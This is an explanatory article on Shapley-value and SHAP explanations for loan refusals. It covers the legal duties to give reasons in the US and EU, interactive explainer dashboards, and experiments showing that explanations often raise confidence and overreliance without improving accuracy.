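| 0 | 0 | −½ |

Shapley values can give all the credit to a feature that doesn't affect the result. In one case, both features are 1 and the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output, so changing the second has no effect. The average output is ¾. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output by ¼, but learning it after the second lowers it by ¼, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning the second feature raises the expected output by ½ if it comes first and by nothing if it comes last, so its Shapley value is ¼.

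The follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no rule, and a case, in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. The proofs don't show how common such rules are in practice. For five features, for instance, the paper proves that at least 14 of about 4.3 billion possible rules give some relevant feature a value of zero. It describes its bounds as loose, and the true number may be far higher.

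How serious this critique is depends on what "relevant" should mean. In the two-feature example, the second feature is irrelevant to this one output, but it changes the output by 2 whenever the first feature is 0. That is a reason to give it some credit when explaining how the case came to differ from the average, but not when looking for a way to change the result, because changing it alone achieves nothing and no minimal remedy includes it. The definition also considers every possible combination of inputs, including ones that no real applicant has, and the examples treat all combinations as equally likely. The critique therefore shows that a ranking by Shapley value is a poor guide to what a refused person should work on, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

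The critics have narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the idea of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blamed only the payoff, which is normally the expected output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts one replacement, based on sufficiency, in which a group of features has a payoff of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, the first feature then gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0, as the critics wanted.

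Even with this repair, applicants can't learn from the contributions what they need to change. At both banks in the earlier example, an applicant who fails on income and payment record gets ½ for each under the new payoff, just as the old one gave −½ for each. The sufficient sets themselves are more useful, because a remedy has to break every sufficient reason for the refusal. At the bank that requires both, low income and missed payments are each enough for a refusal, so the applicant must fix both. At the bank that requires only one, they are enough only together, so the applicant can fix either. Finding these sets can take a lot of computation for a large model, but a bank with a short scoring formula could list them.

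### What American lenders have to say

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the main reasons they actually used. The official commentary on the regulation adds that giving more than four is unlikely to help applicants.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of finding the reasons, along with others that give similar results. The lender can look for the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For an additive formula, these are Shapley values with two different reference groups. Consider the applicant who scored 20, with neither a high income nor a clean record:

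| Comparison group | Income | Payment record | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | −15 | Income and payment record |
| Applicants who just passed, with 60 | −40 | 0 | Income |

The second letter is more helpful because a clean record would bring this applicant only to 50, which is still a refusal, while a high income would bring them to 60. A lender with a more complex model can follow the same steps with SHAP by computing the contributions, ranking the features that lowered the score, and translating the top few into standard phrases. The reasons it gives will then depend on every choice that changes a Shapley value, including whether to use the marginal or the conditional version.

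American law doesn't require a lender's refusal letter to tell the applicant how to get approved. The official commentary on the rule even lets the lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The purpose of listing reasons is closer to accountability, since the list lets applicants spot a wrong entry or suspect discrimination, though they can easily read it as advice.

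In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their model is, and that ticking the nearest box on a sample form isn't enough. In the 2022 circular, the Bureau also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But lenders would still have to give reasons without any circular, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it.

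### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. It mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its introductory recitals, which led to years of argument over whether this right existed.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court relied on the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The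 court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The AI Act's right to explanation covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, so refused borrowers probably can't count on this right before then. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

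The rules seem to call for different explanations:

| Rule | What a refused borrower can expect | Explanation that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The main specific reasons | A short list from contributions, with a suitable comparison group |
| GDPR, as the court reads it | How the system used their data to reach the result | A plain account of the procedure, with counterfactuals |
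| GDPR right to contest | Enough information to dispute the decision | The data used, the reasons that counted, and the rule or threshold |
| AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of the whole decision, including what staff did |

None of them seems to call for a SHAP plot on its own.

### Legal experts look at SHAP plots

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts to act as an invented bank's legal consultant and assess explanations of the bank's refusals against the GDPR. The bank's model was a random forest trained on real German credit data. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers also held six interviews.

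All nine experts saw a SHAP plot for the whole model, and they generally found it unhelpful because it contained nothing about the customer. One suspected it was misleading because it could suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. A customer might have mistaken a feature's contribution for a remedy and moved the money.

Eight of them also saw a SHAP plot for the individual refusal. They disagreed about whether customers could understand the plot or use it to contest the decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Several would have preferred plain text. One said customers would at least know where to inquire further.

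Six experts judged counterfactuals from DiCE. A small majority thought these would let a customer contest the decision, but again not check whether it was lawful. One said the counterfactuals seemed great for making a customer happy but didn't help assess the risk of discrimination. Four saw explanations written as if-then rules and disagreed about whether these were clear.

With so few participants, the comparisons between methods are only suggestive, and State and colleagues don't claim that the results apply generally. The test also didn't cover the court's ruling on meaningful information. But the participants were specialists in law and AI, and even they found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. In half the refusals they saw, the model had wrongly classed a customer as high-risk, but the experts' comments on the explanations didn't clearly differ between correct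 and mistaken refusals.

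## Interactive explainer dashboards

The legal experts in that study worked from finished explanations, so they couldn't try a different income, move the bank's threshold or see how the model treated other customers. An explainer dashboard contains much the same numbers and plots as a printed explanation, but adds controls that let people choose a case, change its entries, move the threshold and compare groups.

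### Three dashboards

explainerdashboard is a free software package for building such screens. Its developer, oegedijk (2020), in *Introducing explainerdashboard*, argued that SHAP and similar methods had made predictions easy for data scientists to explain, but that managers and regulators still needed a way to inspect a model without programming. Google's *The What-If Tool*, which announced a similar product in 2018, also mentions people who can't write code. Microsoft recommends its Responsible AI dashboard to data scientists, product managers and risk officers, among others.

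| Question | explainerdashboard | What-If Tool | Responsible AI dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong, and for whom? | Error counts and precision plots | Performance and fairness tab | Model overview, fairness and error analysis |
| What does it rely on, in general or in one case? | Permutation importance, SHAP values | SHAP values, if the builder supplies them | Overall and individual feature importance |
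| What would change this output? | What-if tab | Editable entries, nearest case with the other result | What-if controls, generated counterfactuals |
| What is in the data? | No separate panel | Features tab | Data analysis |
| What would change the outcome in the world? | No panel | No panel | Causal analysis |

explainerdashboard and the What-If Tool also draw *partial dependence plots*. For these, the software gives every case the same value of one feature, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In the loan example, the average score is 35 if nobody has a high income and 75 if everybody does. For postcode it is 55 either way.

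The causal panel needs the most caution. Microsoft describes it as estimating real-world effects from historical data alone, which works only if the data cover everything that matters. For instance, if the bank doesn't record whether applicants have steady jobs, the panel may show the effect of steady jobs as an effect of clean records.

Google seems to have stopped developing the What-If Tool. Its latest release dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats. In 2022, a Google developer turned down a feature request on the What-If Tool's official Google Groups forum because there were no plans to add features of that kind. As of May 2025, the code had last changed in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. The same site shows that explainerdashboard's code was updated more recently, in January 2026.

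Microsoft still promotes the dashboard version in its Azure cloud service. In March 2025 it removed an older explanations tab and directed users to the Responsible AI dashboard, a moderator told Smith (2025) in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*. The free version has had less attention. Good First Issue's *microsoft/responsible-ai-toolbox* page, from December 2025, shows no code changes since February 2025.

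### Changing one applicant's entries

On a dashboard for the loan model, a user can open the refused applicant's case and change the postcode to one in an affluent area. The score stays at 50, which correctly shows that the model does not use the postcode.

With a more complicated model, a single test like this can mislead. Suppose the bank also took 20 points from people who have missed payments and live outside the affluent areas. The refused applicant has a clean record, so switching the postcode would still change nothing. But somebody from the same area with a high income and missed payments would score 40 instead of 60 and be refused the loan. A partial dependence plot would show an average difference of 10 points between areas, because half of all applicants have missed payments.

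Even a correct what-if test doesn't show who gets loans. To see the gap in approval rates between areas, the user has to open a panel that compares groups.

Changing only the income raises the applicant's score to 90, but just 2.5% of real applicants have the resulting combination of features. A more flexible model's score for such a rare case may be unreliable, though it would look like any other score on the screen. A dashboard can help by showing how many real cases resemble the edited one.

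### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold changes decisions without changing any score. To see the effect on errors, suppose the bank lent to 400 people regardless of score, 100 at each of the four possible scores. Of those who scored 20, 40 repaid. The numbers for scores of 50, 60 and 90 were 70, 80 and 95. A threshold control would then show these results:

| Threshold | People approved | Approved people who default | Refused people who would have repaid |
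|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 55 | 40 |
| 60 | 200 | 25 | 110 |
| 90 | 100 | 5 | 190 |

A higher threshold means fewer defaults but more refusals of people who would have repaid. The most profitable threshold depends on what each error costs the bank. If a default loses as much as one good loan earns, the best threshold for the bank is 50. If it loses three times as much, the best threshold is 60, and at five times as much it is 90. These calculations leave out the harm to people who were refused loans they would have repaid.

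The threshold is therefore a policy choice, and the bank can't defend it as something the model learned from the data. If the threshold were 50, the refused applicant would get the loan on the same income.

Ordinary lending records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so a dashboard built on them may show the loans that lost the bank money but not the creditworthy applicants it turned away.

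### Data scientists and planted faults

Dashboards depend on plots that even specialists misread. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used plots from an interpretable model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The data came from American census records, and the researchers had altered some of it to include faults that are common in practice. They asked a question about each problem:

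| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data dated from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

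These counts are generous because the questions directed people to the right features and the researchers credited any sign of confusion or suspicion. The question about the old data, whether the model would work well on current data, almost gave the answer away.

The filled-in ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

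Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Each person saw plots from one of the two tools. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared to matter most, which made the explanations nonsensical.

Few respondents could say what the plots showed. In explanations of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described the axis with the scores, and only 1.9% did so for the overall ranking of features. About half didn't understand the axis at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

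The nonsensical plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no significant effect on how many people voiced suspicions or on how ready people thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it ready. One person who saw the nonsensical SHAP plots listed the traits of a high earner and wrote that they made "actual sense".

People who saw the interpretable model's plots answered factual questions about them more accurately than people who saw SHAP plots, and found the task less demanding. The interpretable model was also about as accurate as the one explained with SHAP, which is a good reason to use interpretable models where possible. More experienced respondents read the plots better and were more reluctant to release the model, which suggests that training helps.

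### Do the controls help?

The survey used fixed images, so people could not investigate anything odd. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested whether interactive tools do better. They gave 119 practitioners a version of the same census data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Some used the What-If Tool or Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, which shares several panels with the Responsible AI dashboard. Others got fixed plots, and a comparison group got only hints on how to produce explanations themselves.

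| What participants had | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed plots, interpretable model | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Fixed SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The dashboard users did no better than people with fixed plots, and reported more effort. Each question had five options, two of which the researchers counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%.

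The researchers think people settled for answers that seemed good enough, but guessing would explain the dashboard results about as well. Three of the five options were designed to look plausible, so random guessing would pick one of them 60% of the time. Dashboard users picked one 63% of the time.

The comparison group wrote more code and read more documentation, which probably helped them understand the model. They could make their own explanations, so the result doesn't show that people are better off without explanations. The result also comes from a single session, and everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of how well they did. A team that used a dashboard for months, with a real decision at stake, might do considerably better.

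### Rated clarity and tested understanding

People can find a dashboard clear without understanding the model. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added panels for permutation importance, partial dependence and KernelSHAP to DashAI, a free program for training models without programming. They asked ten novices and ten experts to produce and interpret the explanations. All 20 completed the permutation importance task, 18 the partial dependence task and 16 the KernelSHAP task.

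Most participants agreed that the explanations were useful and accurate. Novices tended to rate them higher than experts, who wanted more detail, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The study did not separately test whether participants understood the model, and novices have little basis for judging whether an explanation is accurate. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations made people more confident about when to rely on the model, but every participant got explanations, so there was no comparison group. They caution that their trust questionnaire had questionable reliability.

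### Explanations in words

Some developers use a language model to put SHAP values into words. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) reports how five laypeople and two doctors rated explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. On a scale from 1 to 5, the laypeople gave SHAP plots alone an average of 1.55. Adding text from ChatGPT raised this to 2.64, and giving ChatGPT background information about the features and the task raised it to 3.28. The doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 to 4.2. The ratings measure how clear the explanations seemed, and the study did not test what readers had learned.

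The text can contain wrong numbers. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient in question, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to its instructions. With the same mistake in the loan example, the refused applicant would read that they had scored 55 instead of 50.

Text explanations can also include claims that didn't come from the model being explained. In one published explanation, ChatGPT wrote that a patient's high liver enzyme level was "possibly due to alcohol use". The data contained laboratory results and demographic details, but nothing about drinking. ChatGPT added the link from general medical knowledge. The link is reasonable, but the patient could easily think the model had detected a drinking problem. The study used GPT-4o, and newer language models probably make fewer mistakes with the numbers. They can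 still add plausible background, especially when instructed to give context.

For the refused applicant, a language model might explain the values −20 and +15 like this: "Your clean payment record helped your application, but your income was too low. With a higher income, you will be approved." The clean record raised the score but did not change the chance of approval. The two values also don't support the promise of approval, because they include neither the threshold nor the rules the bank will use next year. Software can check that the numbers in a text match the calculation, but someone who knows the model has to check claims like these.

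Simplifying an explanation can make it harder to check. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to explain recommended settings for an ore-crushing machine. In informal feedback, three experts found the texts helpful and accurate but skipped the detailed breakdown, and one with no background in SHAP couldn't follow the section on SHAP values. Darm and colleagues therefore put a one-sentence summary first, rounded the figures and removed the raw values.

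These are good changes for a busy operator, but a supervisor should still be able to see the values. In the published example, a request for a coarser product lowers the recommended pressure by about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore raises it by about 0.5 bar. A reader can check that these add up to the stated reduction of 3 bar, but can't check either figure without the original calculation.

### Who can use a dashboard, and what goes wrong

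Dashboards best serve teams that have time, access to the data and training in reading the plots. A developer can trace a cluster of errors to badly filled-in ages, and an auditor can compare groups that the bank's own report left out. A manager with ten minutes would probably learn more from a short page that a specialist has prepared. Refused applicants seldom get to use a dashboard, although PyPI, the site that distributes explainerdashboard, lists explanations for customers among the package's goals.

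Users who move a slider and see the score change at once can feel that they understand the model, but they have learned only one fact about one case. In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the group without ready-made explanations got more answers right than the other groups but was less confident in them. Users can check their understanding by predicting the new score before moving the slider, and if the result often surprises them, they don't yet understand the model.

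Many controls also make it easy for users to keep searching until they find a reassuring view. At the loan model's threshold of 60, approval rates in the two kinds of area differ by 80 percentage points. At a threshold of 90, the rates are 45% and 5%, so the gap is only 40 points, although people in affluent areas are still nine times as likely to get a loan. If the user goes back to 60 and selects only applicants with high incomes, the gap disappears because all of them get loans.

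All these figures are correct, but the last one shows only that the bank treats people with the same income alike. It hides how few people outside the affluent areas get loans. The person choosing the view may also want a favorable result. Microsoft suggests sharing a PDF summary of its dashboard's findings with colleagues "to build trust and get their approval".

Teams can guard against this by choosing the groups and the threshold before they open the dashboard, and by reporting these settings with the results. Anyone who receives a screenshot should check which cases it covers. Microsoft's dashboard always shows the name of the selected group at the top left, according to the company's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*.

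The builder's choices are harder to notice. According to its documentation, explainerdashboard lets the builder switch off whole tabs, including the what-if tab, or fix a plot to one feature and hide the menu for choosing another. Microsoft's dashboard also limits the display to 5,000 cases, so a group that makes up one in 1,000 customers would have about five members on the screen.

A builder can also accidentally leave out something important. The loan formula doesn't use postcodes, so the builder might naturally load only incomes and payment records into the dashboard. Every panel would work correctly, but an auditor couldn't compare approval rates by area.

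## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A loan officer who reads a model's score and its explanation has to decide whether to follow the score. In experiments on decisions like this, explanations often make people more confident, or more willing to accept the model's advice, without making them right more often. Explanations clearly improve decisions in a few settings.

### Five outcomes

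An explanation can affect people in five ways, which studies often run together:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | For a loan officer who sees the refused applicant's Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity, usefulness or satisfaction | Finds the chart clear |
| Feeling confident | Ratings of how sure people are | Feels surer about refusing |
| Predicting the model | People guess the output before they see it | Knows that a high income would give a score of 90 |
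| Following the advice | How often, or how closely, people go along with the model | Refuses the loan, as the model recommends |
| Deciding correctly | Comparison with the right answer | Refuses someone who would have defaulted |

People can like an explanation they don't understand. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular health professionals praised SHAP charts, often because the charts matched their clinical experience. One of them said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A chart that matches a doctor's expectations is reassuring even when the prediction is wrong.

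Following advice and deciding correctly are especially easy to confuse, because they are the same whenever the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the experiment included only cases with correct advice, so people who accepted all the advice would have got a perfect score.

Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications, and its advice is right for 70 of them:

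| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All advice followed | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

With explanations, the officer follows the advice in 13 more cases, but the advice is wrong in 10 of them, so accuracy falls by 7 points. Following a model's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*, and it doubles here: the officer follows two-thirds of the wrong advice, up from a third.

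The same change in behaviour can also raise accuracy. If the model were right for 95 of the 100 applications, and the officer followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, correct decisions would rise from about 85% to 87%. Decisions can therefore improve in an experiment with a very accurate model even though people have become worse at catching its mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

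### More confidence, but no clear gain in accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value in an experiment that measured how much people liked the explanations, how confident they were and how often they decided correctly. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

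For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the raw data. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The other cases had no explanation, for comparison. The researchers randomly varied which version of the Shapley value the chart used. Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

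The results are odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| How the version fills in missing features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| With averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| With any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
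| From the reference group (marginal) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| From the reference group, one feature at a time | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| To fit the known features (conditional) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From cases altered to get another result | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| From cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of greater confidence by 49% to 58%. For somebody who would otherwise rate half of their decisions "strong", a 58% increase in the odds raises that share to 61%.

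The version that people found clearest did not significantly raise their confidence, and the three versions that raised confidence most were not rated significantly clearer than average. If a bank chose explanations by asking staff which they liked, it would learn little about how those explanations affect decisions.

The accuracy estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or harm. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with the clearest version would run from about 77% to 87%. For the marginal version, the default in widely used SHAP tools, it would run from about 68% to 81%.

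Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to defer to the model, but they infer this from the rise in confidence. They don't report whether people accepted more wrong scores when they had an explanation. People did much worse on cases where the model's score was further off, which suggests that they relied on the score in general. More confidence can also help, for example when an analyst is usually right but always unsure.

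The researchers also checked whether standard computer tests of explanations predict how people respond. One such test measures *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, by removing the features the explanation ranks highest and tracking how quickly the model's predictions become less certain. None of the tests predicted clarity or people's confidence well. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

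### Clinicians and a biased model

A rise in confidence is most dangerous when the model is wrong. Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that situation in an experiment published in 2023 and described in the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians chest X-rays and descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

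Each clinician then got predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
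| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's explanations pointed to features of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong. But the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and this difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so even its upper end is less than the 11 points lost.

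One possible reason is that clinicians don't turn to explanations when they need them most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tracked where physicians looked as they considered safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at any of the four kinds of explanation when a recommendation was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they had looked at them, which is another reason not to treat favourable ratings as a measure of use.

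A trial of SHAP in surgery measured how readily clinicians followed recommendations and how much they liked the system. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before and after they received a recommendation, either alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical terms. They accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they would like to use the system frequently averaged 2.97 with the recommendation alone, 3.63 with the SHAP plot and 4.08 with both the plot and the clinical explanation.

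The trial is good evidence that clinicians want explanations in their own terms, but it doesn't show that such explanations improve treatment. It measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is right. Clinicians who reported more trust and satisfaction also tended to accept more of the advice, so a well-written explanation of a bad recommendation might do harm.

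*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding.

Much of the medical research is weak. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when software also highlighted parts of the scan. The gain from adding the highlighting was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

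### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

An alternative to explaining single outputs is to show people the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people catch errors, in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments.

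In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could therefore measure predicting the model, following it and deciding correctly as separate outcomes:

- People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions.
- They followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. This cost them accuracy, because on ordinary apartments the model was better than they were.
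- People who saw a formula were worse at correcting one of the model's large errors.

The error concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and didn't adjust for the odd combination. All the groups with a model overestimated the price, but those who could see the formula stayed closer to its prediction. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. People who saw a formula also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

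Confidence was a poor predictor of behaviour here too. People who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, but the main results held.

The later experiments suggest that people missed the error because they had too much to look at. When participants had to estimate each price before they saw the model, those shown its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen marked an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. A warning such as "few past applicants resemble this one" might therefore help a bank more than another chart would.

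### Where explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the strongest evidence that explanations help. Factory workers at Siemens inspected pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone got the model's score, and a randomly chosen part of each group also got a *heatmap*, which colours the areas that influenced the score.

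*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates, here the share of faulty cases that people got right and the share of sound ones. It rose in both groups:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
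| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved in every respect and spent no more time on each picture. They did slightly better than the model alone, which scored 95.6%. The radiologists improved because they accepted more of the model's correct predictions, but they also overruled fewer of its wrong ones, so the heatmap raised both their accuracy and their overreliance. With a less accurate model, the same behaviour could have lowered their accuracy.

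In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists also diagnosed skin cancer more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Explanations can therefore help professionals make correct decisions, so the Michigan result isn't a general rule.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. In their theory, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they may as well trust the model or ignore it.

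Five studies with 731 people tested the theory, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, explanations made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, a 50 by 50 grid, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, because following the highlighted path is far easier than solving the maze.

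The other studies also supported the theory. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") reduced overreliance less than a highlighted path, which takes less effort to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Many experiments pay participants a flat fee, so they may overstate how careless people would be when their own money or their patients' health is at stake. Time pressure at work, however, could make people more careless.

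The maze explanations always had a visible flaw when the answer was wrong, which is true of few real explanations. The factory heatmaps were also fairly easy to check, because a worker could compare the coloured spot with a picture of a faultless product and see whether a part was missing. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to judge whether there is a lesion there.

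Shapley values expose some errors in a loan decision but not others. Suppose an officer reviews a refusal in which income contributed −20 points:

| What is wrong | What the officer can notice |
|---|---|
| The bank recorded a high income as low | The applicant's payslips contradict the chart, and the correct score is 40 points higher |
| The model has no feature for a well-paid job that starts next month | Nothing on the chart is false, so the officer has to think of asking |
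| The formula gives income more weight than it deserves | Nothing, because the values add up just as neatly |

A loan officer can easily check for a wrong entry in an application, but finding bias in the model would require studying how past borrowers repaid. A SHAP chart is therefore most likely to improve decisions when officers have the applicant's documents and the main danger is a wrong entry. When the danger is a biased model, test results for different groups are a better safeguard.

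### From professionals to lay people

Checking is also easier for people who know the subject, so results from professionals may not apply to the public. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran similar experiments with both groups. They asked 623 lay people to judge whether moles in photographs were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases, a much harder task.

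Each lay participant judged 12 pictures, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only its prediction and how sure it was. Others also got a heatmap, similar pictures, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older language model. Compared with working alone, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
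| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six, but they did the most harm when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would beat predictions alone only if that model was right more than about 58% of the time. The average also doesn't show that the harm falls on the people whose moles the AI misjudged.

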